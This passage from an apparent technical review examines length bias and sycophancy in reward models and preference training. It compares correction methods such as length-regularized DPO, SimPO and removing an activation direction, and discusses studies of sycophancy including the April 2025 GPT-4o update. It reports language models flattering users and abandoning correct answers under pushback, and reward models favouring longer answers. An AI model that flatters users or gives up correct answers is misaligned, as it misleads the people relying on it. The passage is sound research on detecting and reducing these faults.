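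Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated scores to label pairs for DPO. Training lengthened Llama 3's answers from 1,967 to 2,404 characters with the original scores, but shortened them to 1,867 with the calibrated scores. The calibrated scores also gave a higher length-controlled win rate, 51.4% compared with 41.8%.

They then evaluated the trained models on eight tests, including tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. DPO with the original scores lowered the average by 1.8 to 8.4 points across the four combinations of language model and reward model. The calibration recovered about a third to two thirds of the loss. The fixed penalty recovered nearly as much, and slightly more in one combination. A length-biased reward can therefore reduce accuracy on tasks unrelated to style.

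### Changing the policy's own loss

DPO has no separate reward model to correct. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual RLHF objective and subtract α points for every token in the answer. They then solve for the reward as in ordinary DPO. Writing gain(y) for log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], the probability they fit to the labels becomes

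P(winner preferred) = σ((1/β) · [gain(winner) − gain(loser)] + α · [length(winner) − length(loser)]).

If the winner is longer, the length term explains part of its win, so the pair changes the policy less. At the start of training, the gains are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the length term changes that weight to 0.38 if the winner is 50 tokens longer and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

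In hh-rlhf, the preferred answers average 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76. A small model trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long as either. When trained with the length term, the model wrote answers only slightly longer than before training.

In this experiment, penalizing length also worked better than limiting how far the policy could move from the starting model. Training with a small β kept answers short too, but models trained with a larger β and the length term had similar average lengths and clearly higher win rates, with improvements close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. These models had moved further from the starting model in KL divergence.

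In a run on hh-rlhf, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked there while length and divergence kept rising, so without a correction it would have been best to stop at that point. With the length term, the win rate kept improving and ended higher, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the divergence.

The evidence that the length term corrected the reward is weaker. On the training pairs, the implicit reward had little or no relation to length even in ordinary DPO. On answers written by the trained policies, length explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variance, both with and without the correction. Some of this relation is unavoidable because DPO's implicit reward sums the gains over all of an answer's tokens.

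Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token as the reward:

r(x, y) = c · log π(y | x) / length(y),

where c is a constant. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1, so that an answer of 100 tokens totals −100 and one of 200 tokens totals −200. If raters preferred the longer answer, a loss based on totals would have to raise its average from −1 to −0.5 just to bring the two level. With averages, both answers start level. When the researchers took out the division by length, the model produced longer and worse answers.

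SimPO also leaves the starting model out of the loss and requires the preferred answer to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. With one version of Mistral 7B, its length-controlled win rate was 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 17.4% for length-regularized DPO. But the higher win rate doesn't show that SimPO removed more length bias. With Llama 3, answers averaged 1,899 characters before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. DPO had not made the answers longer, yet SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 4.4 points higher, so most of that advantage probably came from something other than controlling length.

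### Comparing the corrections

The table compares each method with similar training that leaves out the correction. The correlations for the first two methods each come from one reward model, while the correlation for the subtracted curve is an average over 33 reward models. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method | Correlation of reward with length | Answer length | Length-controlled win rate | Other tests |
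|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts (2023) | 0.18 → 0.14 | −15% | – | – |
| ODIN (2024) | 0.42 → 0.01 | – | – | TruthfulQA: 33.9% → 34.6% |
| Length-regularized DPO (2024) | – | about −50% | 15.1% → 17.4% | MT-Bench: 7.3 → 7.4 out of 10 |
| SimPO (2024) | – | −1% | 40.3% → 44.7% | – |
| Bias fitting (2025) | – | −31% | 58.6% → 62.2% | IFEval: 17.4% → 19.0% |
| Subtracted curve (2025) | 0.29 → 0.02 | −22% | 41.8% → 51.4% | Average of eight: 60.5% → 61.9% |

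The rows differ in models, data and baselines, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains. For length-regularized DPO, the change in length comes from the run on hh-rlhf, and the other figures come from Meng and colleagues' experiments with Mistral.

Dubois and colleagues found that the length-controlled win rate can overrate a model whose answers are too brief, so it is also not an independent check on these corrections.

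### When a correction overshoots

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested the fixed penalty and the subtracted curve on RM-Bench, which varies the style of good and bad answers. The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on both. The table shows accuracy for FsfairX, one of the reward models Huang and colleagues used.

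| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracted curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Adjusted neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the curve reversed the bias. The model then favoured plain answers about half as strongly as it had favoured elaborate ones. Overall accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the reversal. With a second reward model, the same method gave almost balanced accuracy, at 69.5% on easy pairs and 67.0% on hard ones. Whether the correction overshoots therefore depends on the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues likewise found that, after the correction, most of the recent reward models they tested on AlpacaEval favoured shorter answers to the same prompt.

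When Shinoda and colleagues trained language models on labels from the corrected rewards, subtracting the curve raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations they tried but lowered the ordinary win rate in three. A lower ordinary win rate isn't enough to show overcorrection, because the judge may favour length. The RM-Bench results are stronger evidence because the better answer is known on that benchmark.

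The last row of the table shows the researchers' own alternative. They look for individual neurons whose activations rise or fall with length or with one of four other surface features, such as bold type and exclamation marks, and hold them at their median values. This affects less than 2% of the network. It avoids overcorrection in FsfairX, mainly because it corrects so little. Accuracy on hard pairs did not improve, and a Llama 3 model trained on the resulting labels wrote answers only 1% shorter than when trained with the original reward. Its win rate still rose by about 1.5 points, with or without the control for length.

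### Should the correlation be zero?

Several of these methods are designed to make the reward uncorrelated with length, which is the wrong target if longer answers tend to be better. Let the reward be r = q + b·L, where q is the answer's true quality, L its length and b the bias. Suppose quality rises with length, so that q = a·L + e, where e is the part of quality unrelated to length. To remove the correlation, a correction has to subtract (a + b)·L from r. This leaves e = q − a·L, which gives the longer of two equally good answers a lower score.

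In the earlier example, answers of about 1,800 characters scored 0.8 points more on average than answers of about 900. If 0.5 of those points reflected better content, the right correction would subtract only 0.3 from A's lead of 0.4, and A would still win. Subtracting the curve removes all 0.8 points, so B wins.

Huang and colleagues state that their method assumes the true difference in quality between two answers is zero on average, whatever their lengths. For cases where this assumption fails, they add a constant that sets how much of the curve to subtract. A constant of 0.375 would give the right result in the example. But a developer can't tell from scored answers alone how much of the relation between length and score reflects real quality, so they would need human judgements of quality to choose the constant.

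Zhao and colleagues have the same doubt about their own method. They point out that people often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and that some users ask for long answers. Applying the same correction to every prompt can't suit both a user who wants a one-line definition and one who wants a detailed report. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this with a component that analyses the prompt and, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, reweights the reward accordingly.

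A better target is for length to have no effect between answers of equal quality. This can be tested directly with counterfactual pairs, but not with a correlation over natural answers. Even this target may not match what people want. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters usually rejected the lengthened answers, so a reward model that mildly disfavoured padding would have agreed with them more often than a neutral one.

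### Curating the training pairs

Developers can also try to remove the bias from the data before training. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing pairs by length, but this worked on only one of three datasets. In a newer approach, used for OffsetBias, a language model writes extra pairs that counteract known biases.

Huang and colleagues told several language models to answer briefly, normally or at length, then had ten leading reward models of August 2024 judge the answers. Win rates varied least with these instructions under the reward model trained on OffsetBias, by 15% on the researchers' measure, compared with 38% under the most sensitive model. On 17 pairs designed to expose length bias, the OffsetBias model chose correctly in 14, and one of the others failed on all 17. Those pairs come from the same work as its training data, so the result may be weak evidence of how the OffsetBias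 model handles other kinds of padding.

Fein and colleagues found a reversed length bias in some of the models they tested, which suggests that curation may overcorrect too. Removing a length probe from several of those models did not lower the overall correlation between reward and length.

### Labels, reward, behaviour and harm

None of the six methods in the table changes what human raters prefer, but bias fitting and the subtracted curve do affect labels assigned by a reward model. Bias fitting produced pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers were closer in length.

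The evidence that a correction removes the reward model's length bias is strongest for bias fitting, because the Qwen reward model ended up picking the longer answer about as often as the raters did. ODIN and the subtracted curve remove the pooled correlation between reward and length, but ODIN's reward model still picked the longer answer more often than the raters, and the subtracted curve can reverse the bias. The product of experts removes only part of the bias. The experiments on length-regularized DPO and SimPO don't show that the bias is gone.

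A method can still change a model's behaviour without cleanly fixing the reward. The product of experts, bias fitting, the subtracted curve and length-regularized DPO all led to shorter answers than the same training without them. SimPO did not produce shorter answers than DPO on Llama 3. ODIN's comparisons show better answers at a given length, which is a different improvement from shorter answers.

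There is much less evidence about harm. Only the subtracted curve and the fixed penalty clearly recovered accuracy lost during preference training, and in every combination the model still scored lower than before DPO. Part of that loss must have come from something other than length, or from length bias that the corrections missed. Most of the other reported improvements are based on GPT-4's preferences. People preferred the corrected model's answers in the two studies that asked them to compare, but neither study measured whether the shorter answers left out anything the user needed.

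## Does sycophancy come from the preference labels?

Sycophancy comes only partly from the preference labels. A reward that favours agreement makes a model more sycophantic, but several open models were already sycophantic before their developers trained them on preferences. Preference training can also increase sycophancy when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones.

Raters' preference for agreement is one of four possible sources of sycophancy. A model may learn it earlier, from pre-training or from the answers it imitates in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It may also learn it from the models that wrote the answers being compared, regardless of how raters judged those answers. Finally, the training objective may amplify a difference that would have stayed small if the model had only imitated the preferred answers. Most experiments change more than one of these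 at once.

### Selecting answers with Claude 2's preference model

Sharma and colleagues tested how sycophancy changes as a reward model gains more influence over the answers. They used Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. With it, they applied best-of-N, with N up to 32, to answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful.

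"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" measures three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means praising an argument more when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy when the user suggests an answer. Mimicry means discussing a poem under the wrong poet's name because the user misattributed it, even though the model can identify the real poet.

Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as N grew, but feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model. The researchers plot these changes but don't give their size in the text. The covariance formula allows mimicry to move in opposite directions under the same reward because the drift depends on which answers the starting model gives, and the starting models and prompts differed.

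The researchers then repeated the best-of-N experiment with an opening exchange added to the reward model's input, in which the user asked for truthful replies and the assistant agreed. The selected answers were consistently less sycophantic than those selected without the exchange. Both versions selected from the same answers, so the difference must come from the reward. This doesn't show that human raters caused the reward model's preference for more sycophantic answers. The reward model also learned from AI judgements and from its own pre-training, and a rater who saw the user ask for the truth might have chosen differently too.

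A further test separates the reward model's errors from those of the model writing the answers. The researchers told Claude 1.3 to agree with users' misconceptions and sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that picked a truthful answer whenever one existed still returned a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. Claude 1.3 had apparently written no truthful answers in those cases, so no reward model could have picked one. With Claude 2's reward model, the figure was about 75%, so errors in the reward model account for the 50-point difference.

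The same reward model preferred persuasive agreement to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred the correction, though it still chose agreement 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% may therefore be due to the bare correction's lack of explanation or its shorter length.

Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning, and inferred that pre-training and SFT had probably contributed. They add that a reward that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained.

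### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic in the wide sense, in that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

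OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

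Changing the weights on different reward signals can reverse which response the combined reward favors, even if every rater's judgement stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.5 points above agreement, and user ratings score agreement 1 point above a correction. The correction leads by 0.2 points if the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, but agreement leads by 0.1 if the main signal's share falls to 60%.

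Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial was also a poor check on a reward built from user ratings, since both depend on whether people like a reply. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study, for instance, gave higher ratings to replies that took their side.

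OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post compares models trained with and without the thumbs signal, or reports how often either version gave sycophantic answers. The rollback undid all the changes at once, so the return to normal behaviour doesn't show which change caused the sycophancy. Also, a thumbs-up is a user's rating of one reply they received, whereas a preference label compares two replies. The episode is good evidence that optimizing for user approval is risky, but weak evidence about the labels in ordinary preference datasets.

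Memory may also have played a part. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question and compared the replies of 14 models with and without it. With a matching profile, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, without any further training. A profile of a different person had little effect.

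### Sycophancy before preference training

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) includes an early test of sycophancy. In each prompt, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or research on language processing. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) cites that work for the finding that larger models are more sycophantic. If this is right, sycophancy must depend on something besides the raters' preferences, because the labels don't change when a developer trains a larger model on them.

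Blank and colleagues found that the effect of model size depends on what the user says. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to the answers. Eleven of the objections, such as "Are you sure?", gave no alternative, and six named a wrong option. The table gives the share of correct answers that the smallest and largest models of each family then abandoned.

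| Model | User only objects | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 24.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.9% | 75.0% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 46.4% | 97.7% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 27.1% | 53.2% |

The larger model gave way more often in two of the three families when the user only objected, but less often in all three when the user named a wrong answer. These models had been through post-training, so the comparison can't show how size affects a base model.

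In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training to find when sycophancy arises. The models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They used the opinion test by Perez and colleagues; SycEval, which counts how often a model abandons a correct mathematical or medical answer when the user pushes back; and ELEPHANT, which measures whether advice protects the user's self-image. The preference stage used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method, APO, for SmolLM3.

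| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
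| Advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Every model's score after SFT was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

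The advice scores are the strongest evidence that sycophancy mostly arises before preference training, since they rose by 27 to 35 points before it and changed by at most 4 points during it. On the opinion test, the percentages overstate this early share because a model that ignored the user would still match their view about half the time. OLMo's score after SFT is 85% of its final score, but the share falls to 68% if we count only the part of each score above 50%. Most of OLMo's later increase came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

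The base models' scores are also hard to interpret. After a paragraph about a user's conservative politics, a model that only predicts text may give a conservative answer because such a person would continue that way. On the pushback test, the base models gave in more often than any later checkpoint, whereas Yao and colleagues found this behaviour largely absent from base models. The results may depend as much on how researchers prompt a base model and filter its incoherent replies as on any tendency to agree.

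Human labels could also have influenced these models before their own preference stage, because much of the SFT data consists of answers written by leading commercial models that had already been through preference training. An experiment that follows one model through its training stages can't trace which behaviors it picked up from other models' answers.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They computed a vector in each model's activations that separated agreeing with the user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. On average, SFT and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3, SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family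 were SFT datasets.

The number of examples is a poor guide to the effect of preference training, though, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the vector more than the rejected ones. The highest-scoring datasets were also full of personas and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the vector may partly track a cheerful tone.

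### A rise without agreeable labels

Blank and colleagues studied the same OLMo 3 model. When challenged without being offered an alternative answer, the model abandoned 12.5% of its correct answers after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage.

OLMo's developers used about 260,000 preference pairs for DPO. They built 125,000 with delta learning, which needs no judge. Qwen3-32B wrote one answer, the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the other, and the larger model's answer was always labeled as preferred. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The rest were longer conversations.

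The researchers retrained the SFT model on each large part separately. The GPT-judged pairs raised the rate to 21.1%, and the delta-learning pairs raised it to 38.1%. When the researchers swapped winners and losers in the delta-learning pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers stayed the same, so the labels caused the change. But these labels recorded only which model wrote each answer, and no rater had expressed a preference for agreement. The swap also reduced the model's accuracy on the full question set from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of its replies contained no readable choice.

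To see how such labels can transfer a habit, let p_C(y) be the probability that the model behind the winning answers writes y, and p_R(y) the probability that the model behind the losing answers does. Given a pair of answers y and y′, the odds that y is the winner are

p_C(y) · p_R(y′) / [p_C(y′) · p_R(y)].

Under Bradley-Terry, the log of these odds is a difference in reward, so the reward that fits the labels is r(y) = log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)]. Substituting it into the formula for the trained policy gives

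π(y) = π₀(y) · [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]^β / Z.

Suppose the winning model gives way to an objection 20% of the time, the losing model 2% and the student 10% before training. The odds of giving way are 12.25 times higher for the winning model than for the losing one. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the student's odds by the square root of 12.25, which is 3.5. The student then gives way 28% of the time, more often than either of the other models. With the labels swapped, it gives way 3% of the time. Blank and colleagues' results have the same pattern. Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its answers, but the student abandoned 38.1% after being trained to prefer Qwen3-32B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's.

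The derivation covers only prompts like those in the training data. Blank and colleagues searched the 10,000 longer conversations and found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the model did not give up a right answer in any of them. The student must therefore have generalized from ordinary prompts to how the two teachers respond when challenged.

The contrast between winning and losing answers seems to matter more than the content of the winning ones. When the researchers trained the SFT model to imitate the winning answers in OLMo's full DPO dataset, the rate rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from both winning and losing answers, including SimPO, raised it to between 32.4% and 44.5%. The imitation run used a higher learning rate than DPO, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The 44.5% figure is also unreliable because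 nearly half of that model's replies after the objection contained no readable answer.

### Searching for the responsible pairs

If the preference pairs had visibly rewarded agreement with the user, developers could remove those pairs. Blank and colleagues had an AI judge score how much each answer endorsed the user's stance. Over the whole dataset, preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally. In 3,761 pairs, the user held a false belief and exactly one answer endorsed it. The endorsing answer won only 10.6% of the time in those pairs, compared with 87.3% when the belief was true.

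These labels clearly penalize agreement with false beliefs, yet the model became more likely to abandon correct answers. This is strong evidence against the simplest account, in which models learn to agree because the labels favor agreement. It doesn't refute Shapira and colleagues' theory, which links the labels on a prompt to the reward on that same prompt, because these labels cover almost no prompts where a user disputes a correct answer. Blank and colleagues also didn't measure whether the trained model endorsed false claims in a user's first message, so training could have reduced that kind of sycophancy while making the model abandon correct answers more often.

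They then tried to find the responsible pairs using the model's activations. On the pushback test, they subtracted the SFT model's average activations from the DPO model's, which gave a vector for the change in behaviour. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations on the losing answer from those on the winning one, and they removed the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to that vector. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs by this method had reduced a different fault by 63%, but here removing 60,000 had little effect.

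Another method ranks pairs by how much relatively more likely the winning answer becomes when the model is told to yield to social pressure. The researchers trained students on the 25,000 highest-ranked delta-learning pairs and on 25,000 random ones. In one set-up, the highest-ranked pairs increased sycophancy by less than 3 points more than the random ones. With OLMo's own training settings, there was no extra increase. The method did find pairs that increased sycophancy in an older mixture of preference data, so its failure here is probably due to OLMo's data.

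The effect depended mostly on the number of pairs. Random samples of the delta-learning data gave these rates:

| Pairs used for training | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the full dataset, were enough to match the official DPO model. The influence appears to be spread thinly over most of the delta-learning pairs, so removing a few tens of thousands would still leave enough to produce it.

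### The teacher's sycophancy or its size

Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on answers from other pairs of teachers in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo 2 families. The log of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). But six of the pairings include Qwen3-0.6B, whose sycophancy rate of 0.6% makes the ratios extreme. Without those six pairings, R² falls to about 0.2, calculated from the published rates.

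The teachers' relative size could explain many of the results equally well. In the Qwen and Llama families, the student became more sycophantic whenever the larger model wrote the preferred answers, and less sycophantic whenever the smaller one did. This happened even with the 14-billion- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, where the larger was slightly less sycophantic (5.3% against 6.7%). Preferring the larger model's answers still raised the student's rate to 24.5%. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, but that may not be enough, since the rates of these two models were already similar.

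OLMo 2 is the informative exception, because its larger model is much less sycophantic than its smaller one. The student's sycophancy rate fell to 11.9% when the larger model's answers were preferred and rose to 17.9% when the smaller model's were. This is what the ratio predicts and the opposite of what size predicts. Sycophancy probably passes from teacher to student when the teachers differ enough in how sycophantic they are, and preferring a stronger model's answers probably has some other effect too.

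The kind of pushback matters here too. OLMo already gave way 97.5% of the time after SFT when the user named a wrong answer, and DPO left that rate almost unchanged at 96.7%. Tülu's official DPO stage, with pairs judged by a GPT model, lowered both of its rates. Retraining Tülu on answers from the two Qwen models raised one rate and lowered the other:

| Tülu 3 | User only objects | User names a wrong answer |
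|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| After official DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| After DPO on Qwen answers | 27.0% | 59.7% |

The retrained model therefore dropped its own answer more readily but adopted the user's wrong answer less often. Adopting the user's answer is closer to sycophancy in the sense of endorsing the user's view. A model that drops its answer may have become more willing to reconsider, which would help when the answer was wrong. Blank and colleagues can't distinguish this willingness from sycophancy, because their test included only questions the model had answered correctly. The test also limited replies to a single letter, so the model couldn't defend its first choice.

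This may explain why the two studies of OLMo seem to disagree about how much DPO increases sycophancy. Sycophancy rose by only 3.3 points on Yang and colleagues' pushback test, compared with 19 points in Blank and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues used objections that grew more forceful over four steps, the last of which cited a source, and the SFT model already gave way to 60.5% of them. Both studies found that DPO raised sycophancy under pushback in OLMo and lowered it in Tülu.

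### Changing only the reward

An experiment that isolates a preference for agreement has to change what the reward favours while keeping the starting model, prompts and training method fixed. The GRPO experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes closest, using rubrics that emphasized or suppressed a value. The rubric that emphasized supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", although the instructions for writing the rubric never mentioned sycophancy.

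The gap in inappropriate agreement grew over training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 at the end. By then, all 20 values showed a difference in the expected direction. But the model still agreed inappropriately 36.9% of the time under the suppressed rubrics, compared with 39.9% under the emphasized ones and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The preference built into the reward therefore accounted for only a small part of this model's inappropriate agreement. Longer training or a stronger tilt might increase that share.

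Those rewards came from AI judges, and the tilt toward agreement in human labels is also modest. In hh-rlhf, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, the two shares were nearly equal. In both datasets, the preference for agreement was stronger when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The reverse was true in Chatbot Arena.

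Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these human labels, but Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about who should label suggests an experiment that would do so. Developers could have the people who wrote the prompts and a group of outsiders label the same pairs, then train one copy of a model on each group's labels. Any consistent difference in sycophancy between the copies would have to come from the raters.

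## Is each bias a single direction inside the reward model?

Length bias is close to a single direction in a reward model's activations. On mathematics problems, removing one direction closed most of the reward gap between short and long correct answers in four of the five reward models tested, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Sycophancy is harder to remove this way. Removing a direction for agreement often makes a reward model endorse fewer wrong suggestions from users, but it then endorses fewer right ones too, and that drop is usually larger.

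### Finding a direction and removing it

Fein and colleagues start from counterfactual pairs for one feature, such as a verbose and a concise solution to the same problem. For each answer they record h, the activations at the last token in the final layer. They average h over the answers with the feature, subtract the average over those without it, and scale the result to length 1:

p = (mean h with feature − mean h without feature) / (length of this difference).

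The vector p is a linear probe, and the dot product p · h measures how far an answer's activations extend in that direction. To remove the direction, the researchers subtract this component from every answer before computing the score:

h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p.

With α = 1, nothing is left along p. This operation is called null-space projection. To remove several directions at once, the researchers first make them perpendicular to each other.

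Suppose a reward model has only two activations, and its reward is the second one. The model penalizes verbosity so heavily that a verbose correct answer scores below a wrong one.

| Answer | Activations | Reward | After removal | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (7, −1) | −1 | (4, 3) | 3 |
| Verbose, correct | (10, −5) | −5 | (4, 3) | 3 |
| Concise, wrong | (3, −4) | −4 | (0, 0) | 0 |

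The difference between the two correct answers is (3, −4), which has length 5, so p = (0.6, −0.8). The three answers have components of 5, 10 and 5 along p. Once these components are removed, the two correct answers have the same reward, and the concise correct answer still scores 3 points higher than the wrong one.

When the reward is a weighted sum η · h, the new reward is η · h − α · (η · p) · (p · h). Removing a direction therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to p · h, at the rate that stops the direction from affecting the score. In the example, η · p is −0.8, so the subtraction adds a bonus for verbosity that cancels the existing penalty.

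### Length in five reward models

The five reward models were an older DeBERTa-based model that OpenAssistant released in 2023, three recent models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and one recent model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). For the length test, a small Llama model wrote a correct and a wrong solution to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, then wrote a longer version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184, and the longer versions 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

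| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than random guessing when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was verbose came from favoring length. The four recent models had the opposite bias and were 7.5 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. Removing the direction closed about three quarters of that gap in three of them and about a quarter in Skywork-Llama-8B, where the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the penalty on verbosity may have been justified, because a model that triples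 the length of a solution can add mistakes or clutter.

The correction slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, the successor to the general test RewardBench, from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa and the AllenAI model each lost about two points, and the three Skywork models each lost less than one. The researchers' statistical test rules out an average loss of five points or more, though that is a generous margin.

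On the same benchmark, the correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the recent models it started between 0.27 and 0.47 and rose slightly, as it should when a length penalty is removed. The correlations can be positive despite the penalty found on GSM8K because RewardBench 2 pools natural answers to many prompts, and the longer ones may be better.

Fein and colleagues also tested the method in best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Huang and colleagues' method of subtracting a length curve nearly eliminated the correlation when all prompts were pooled, but left it at 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. The answers selected after removal had length-controlled win rates of 51 to 54% with four of the reward models, but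 46% with the AllenAI model.

The AlpacaEval experiment also shows that one length direction may not work for every kind of answer. All three Skywork models scored longer AlpacaEval answers slightly higher, although they had penalized verbosity in mathematics. Instead of reusing the GSM8K probe, the researchers built new probes from the longest and shortest answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. A developer would therefore need to know which kind of answer the policy will write before choosing which direction to remove.

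Removing a bias from the reward does not necessarily improve the answers selected with it. In best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points for the four recent models, whose scores had hardly correlated with length among these answers before the removal.

### Hedging, confidence and the order of options

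Reward models also penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A hedged correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one, and a wrong answer should score higher hedged than unhedged. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the four recent models scored the hedged wrong answer above the unhedged one in only 0.7 to 5.6% of cases. Across four test sets, hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points.

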